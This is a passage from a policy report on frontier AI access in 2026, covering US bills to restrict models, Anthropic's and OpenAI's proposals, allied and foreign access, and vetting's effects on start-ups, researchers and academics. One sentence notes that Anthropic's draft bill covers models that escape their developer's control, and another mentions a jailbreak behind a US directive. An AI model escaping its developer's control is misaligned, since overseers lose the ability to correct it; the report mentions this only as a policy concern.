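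King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill "the most promising legislative proposal to date". He likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon become outdated. ARI is warier of private verifiers in general and thinks the government must always be able to act when they fail.

The bill had not become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The AI Kill Switch Act was also introduced this summer. The Center for American Progress describes both bills as early attempts to let the government restrict a model temporarily, with safeguards.

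### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

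Under this draft the Commerce Department couldn't block a model itself. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects the objections:

- Evaluators wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
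- The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- The draft would override many state laws on frontier AI, but the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

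Hashim also gives the draft credit for good rules on company security and for covering models that escape their developer's control.

The FRONTIER Act's approach of acting first is safer than going to court first, provided that a court can review the decision soon afterwards. A judge ruling beforehand would have to assess a new model in a hurry, and with open weights even a short delay could be too long. Going to court first is still defensible, since US judges can issue an emergency order within hours. It might also have protected Anthropic in June, when the known evidence was thin.

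Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him but remains unconvinced, because he thinks a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for. Cimino also said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

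In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training before it produced a dangerous model. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He outlined these measures but did not present them as a bill. According to Axios, the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed the proposal as "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would be shaping the rules to suit itself.

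### Comparing the designs

OpenAI's June blueprint would give officials less power than any of these. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* instead proposes an independent body that certifies which tier each model belongs in. A model not yet shown to be safe could go into a stricter tier until its developer supplied the evidence. The paper compares its proposed standards body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. The comparison understates the problem, because nobody needs the task force's permission to use the internet. The scheme remains an academic proposal.

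| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | Time limits | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Developer's documents and official tests | Usually at least ten working days to respond | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Preliminary finding, then full written findings | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Department hearing, then a court after a final order |
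| Anthropic's draft | Federal court | Commerce Department's case for an imminent risk | Evaluators report such a risk within 72 hours | Court decides before any block |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer | CAISI's evaluation, with the findings made public | Developer can release if CAISI misses its deadline | CAISI cannot block a release |
| Multi-tiered model | Independent evaluation body | Published tests and the model's declared purpose | Stricter tier until the developer proves safety | No appeal in its plan for assigning tiers |

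Almost all of these rights belong to developers. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could bar particular people or categories of people from using a model, but only the developer could ask the department for a hearing. A hospital that lost access would have to rely on the developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to take up its case.

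## Who is left out when access needs a credential

The US directive of June 2026 cut people off because they were foreign, so no certificate or reference could have helped them. Others are left out because they lack an employer, the required documents or anyone with the authority to approve their work.

### Allies and foreign users

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was refused. There was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

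The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited much longer than most users. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Within days the directive ended that arrangement. Reports differ on whether ENISA had already started using the model. On 10 September, Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the agency had access to Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

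The directive explains only part of this delay, because the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June. Newman reports that OpenAI had already given ENISA its restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber. ENISA also had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Being foreign therefore did not always mean a long wait, but it left ENISA dependent on decisions by the US government as well as Anthropic.

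Many European politicians concluded that Europe needs its own models. The European Commission had already proposed a technology package on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off. The Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and is targeting about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but it hasn't settled who will pay. On 19 June it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source frontier model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The French developer Mistral plans to have up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030 (Mistral, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, 2026).

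These projects will take years, and Europe starts far behind. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. More European data centres wouldn't be enough by themselves. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the US could have an American service switched off even if it ran in France.

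Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models, because closing a gap of a few percentage points may not be worth a race. Her argument is sensible for most office work but less convincing for cybersecurity, where the best US models have been well ahead.

For now, the quickest substitute is often a Chinese open-weight model, which no government can switch off once someone has downloaded it. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that start-ups in Europe and the US are also moving to Chinese models. Price may be as good an explanation for this as politics, since Kimi K3 costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

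Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the European reaction is overblown, because the directive was a hasty response to a jailbreak and Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. Reiners is probably right about the motive, but a hospital that relies on a model has to plan for losing it whatever the reason.

### The bargain in the nuclear treaty

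The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, also treats countries unequally, but it offers the less favoured ones something in return. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. All members also promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

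Suppliers have never shared nuclear technology as freely as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's wording suggests. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which gained much of the treaty's benefit without ever having signed it. Still, a treaty member that keeps its commitments has a legal text to cite when a supplier refuses it. Since 2019 the IAEA has also kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for its member states whose normal supply fails.

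Frontier AI has no comparable bargain.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient promises | Not to acquire nuclear weapons | To follow each supplier's terms |
| What it gets in return | A recognised right to peaceful technology | Access that the supplier or the US government can end |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | The supplier, if it hosts the model |
| What happens if supply stops | IAEA fuel reserve as a last resort | Older, rival or open-weight models |

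The US has had chances to guarantee its allies access to American AI. In June, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The EU also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance for building AI supply chains. Reiners reports that when the EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington, his main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, and he did not get it.

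The American AI Exports Program is closer to an exchange, but the buyer gives commercial loyalty in return and does not have to give up any dangerous use of AI. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of American hardware, models and applications. These packages may not include Chinese open-weight models, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). This helps American suppliers compete with China.

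A real non-proliferation bargain for AI would be hard to write. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but a model that finds flaws in a country's own networks can also find them in its neighbours' networks. The recipient could promise to use the model only for defence, and the supplier could check by reading the recipient's requests, but few security agencies would accept that monitoring.

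Smaller deals look more realistic. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, argues that the US government can't promise allies it will never cut them off, but can set clear rules and eventually put them into law. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, proposes that allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for contracts that guarantee access to frontier models. A company that broke its contract could be left with an expensive data centre and no electricity to run it, so it would have a strong reason to lobby against a US government order that forced it to do so. But only countries with energy to spare can make this offer, and lobbying takes time, whereas Anthropic switched off its models on the day the June directive arrived.

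### Small firms and new entrants

A security firm that gets a new model early can use it to win customers from its rivals. Leicht writes that when Anthropic announced Glasswing in April, cybersecurity start-ups found only a limited selection of US corporations on the list of partners. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An excluded start-up would then have to persuade officials as well as the developer to give it access.

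Vetting also favours older firms. A penetration testing firm founded in September 2026 without a recognised credential can't show Anthropic a year of business registration until September 2027.

New AI developers have a different complaint, about the unpublished US framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials explained it. The administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told President Trump that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "entrench the use of models created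 by the largest AI labs". They accepted that some parts may have to stay secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework under freedom of information law.

The excluded companies may not suffer much directly, because the framework is voluntary and leaves out open models. Some people told Nolan that exclusion could even help challengers, who would face fewer regulatory obstacles than the leaders. The larger risk is losing customers. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the one that looks "government-approved", and an open-source developer may have no way to get that approval. Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. The prediction about customers is reasonable, but there is no public evidence yet that they choose models this way.

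The review itself could also burden small developers of closed models more than large ones. During the 30 days, the submitted model reportedly stays in a high-security environment where the developer's employees have limited access to it. A large company can work on its other models in the meantime, but a start-up may not have any others.

Uncertainty matters to investors too. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

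### Researchers, maintainers and small utilities

Independent security researchers often publish under a pseudonym, partly because companies sometimes threaten people who report flaws. They have to reveal their identity to the AI company to get trusted access. Freelancers who write exploits also have to form or join an organisation, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic opens its exploit-writing tier to individuals.

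A company could accept a good record in open-source work instead of a passport, but this would create a serious risk because an attacker can build such a record too. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program included in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had made useful contributions for more than two years and become one of the project's maintainers before adding the backdoor. Jia Tan would have looked like an ideal applicant based on that record. An identity check might not have stopped a spy agency with false papers, but it would have been another obstacle.

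Open-source maintainers can get help without passing any check, because outside organisations can scan their code and report the flaws. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for organisations that help maintainers patch flaws, automate repairs or protect projects against whole classes of attack, and it planned to begin with a few large pilot grants. The fund pays in Claude credits, which reduce the cost of using the model but don't pay volunteers to review its fixes. Anthropic had also given $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations through Glasswing. Since human review is the main bottleneck, cash may be more useful to many projects than a larger sum in credits.

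Small utilities need a different kind of help. About 97% of US public water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer, and many have no security specialist who could fill in an application. Anthropic's code-scanning service wouldn't help most of them either, because it scans code the customer owns, and a small water company mostly runs software bought from someone else. The manufacturer has to find the flaw and write the fix, and the utility still needs someone to install it.

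### Academics

A university researcher may get access from an AI company and still not be allowed to use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) calls this the authorisation gap. The study looked at 15 programmes that offer AI models or computing to researchers. Of the ten that met its criteria, frontier AI companies ran six, universities or consortia ran three, and a public agency ran one. Most offer cheap or free use of AI rather than restricted abilities, though the list includes Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

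Lavinda expected the programmes to have many hidden requirements that only a university could meet. To test this, two separate AI-assisted reviews coded each programme's public documents on ten points, such as who could apply and how long access lasted. Both reviews found only three hidden requirements across all ten programmes, so the evidence did not support the original idea. The documents were much less clear about what happened after an award:

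| What the public documents left out | Programmes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 |
| Any measure of whether people use the access or what they achieve | 7 |
| Who is liable or accountable for use | 5 in one review, 7 in the other |
| A clear path from the award to the intended use without further action by the university | 8 in one review, 9 in the other |

The last row includes unclear and possible problems. Only one review found a definite problem, and only in one programme, Anthropic's team plan for scientists. The reviews also agreed poorly on this question, scoring 0.275 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

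Lavinda then described a first-hand case at an unnamed US university. Lavinda had received a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team, but university policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific information, and what approval they would need. The system automatically created a ticket, but nobody had given a substantive reply 18 days later, or by the time the paper appeared.

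This case shows how an AI company could count 25 seats as awarded while a research team still lacked permission to use them, but one case isn't enough to tell how common such delays are, particularly when the author is the person waiting. Delay would matter more in the Life Sciences Verification Program, where access lasts a year for standard work and about six months for high-risk work. A three-month university review could use up half the shorter term. Lavinda recommends that programmes publish how many recipients start using their access, how long that takes and whether they are still using it after, say, 90 days.

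Pathogen research gives some idea of the longer-term downsides of licensing. In 2010 M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after the US tightened its laws in 2001 and 2002. They compared these with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules didn't cover.

The rules did not reduce the total amount of research. The numbers of papers and authors rose after 2002, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions, as critics had feared it would. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, but fewer papers on anthrax research that didn't involve live, dangerous bacteria. Author turnover was also higher than in *Klebsiella* research. The largest change was that each million dollars of US funding produced between half and a fifth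 as many papers as before.

The rules may not explain all of that increase. After the anthrax letters, the US government greatly increased its spending on biodefence, which could have produced more papers overall but fewer per dollar. The number of organisations registered to hold select agents fell from nearly 300 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, which suggests that some decided the work was no longer worth the trouble. Vetting for AI could similarly lead small laboratories to give up on the restricted models even as total research output grows.

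### When a gate widens access

Vetting can also give people abilities that a company would otherwise withhold from everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public. By October a self-employed researcher could apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept Mythos to itself, vetting greatly benefited the people it admitted without leaving those it refused any worse off.

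Some rationing would happen even without vetting. Leicht points out that, unlike with ordinary software, every additional user of a frontier model needs scarce computing power. If companies sold that power to the highest bidder, a small hospital's security supplier might do worse than under a programme that considers how many people depend on it.

This defence of vetting works well for security and science, where one person's access often helps others. A water company is safer when its software supplier can use Mythos to find flaws, even if the company can't use the model itself. The defence is much weaker for competing businesses. A start-up that can't use Mythos is worse off once its rival can, because customers will compare the two.

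Vetting may also make companies slower to open their models to everyone. Banks, large security firms and leading universities are the customers best able to complain about an overly strict classifier, but they are also the most likely to get a credential that bypasses it. Anthropic and OpenAI could address this concern by publishing how many small, foreign and independent applicants they approve and how long those applicants wait.
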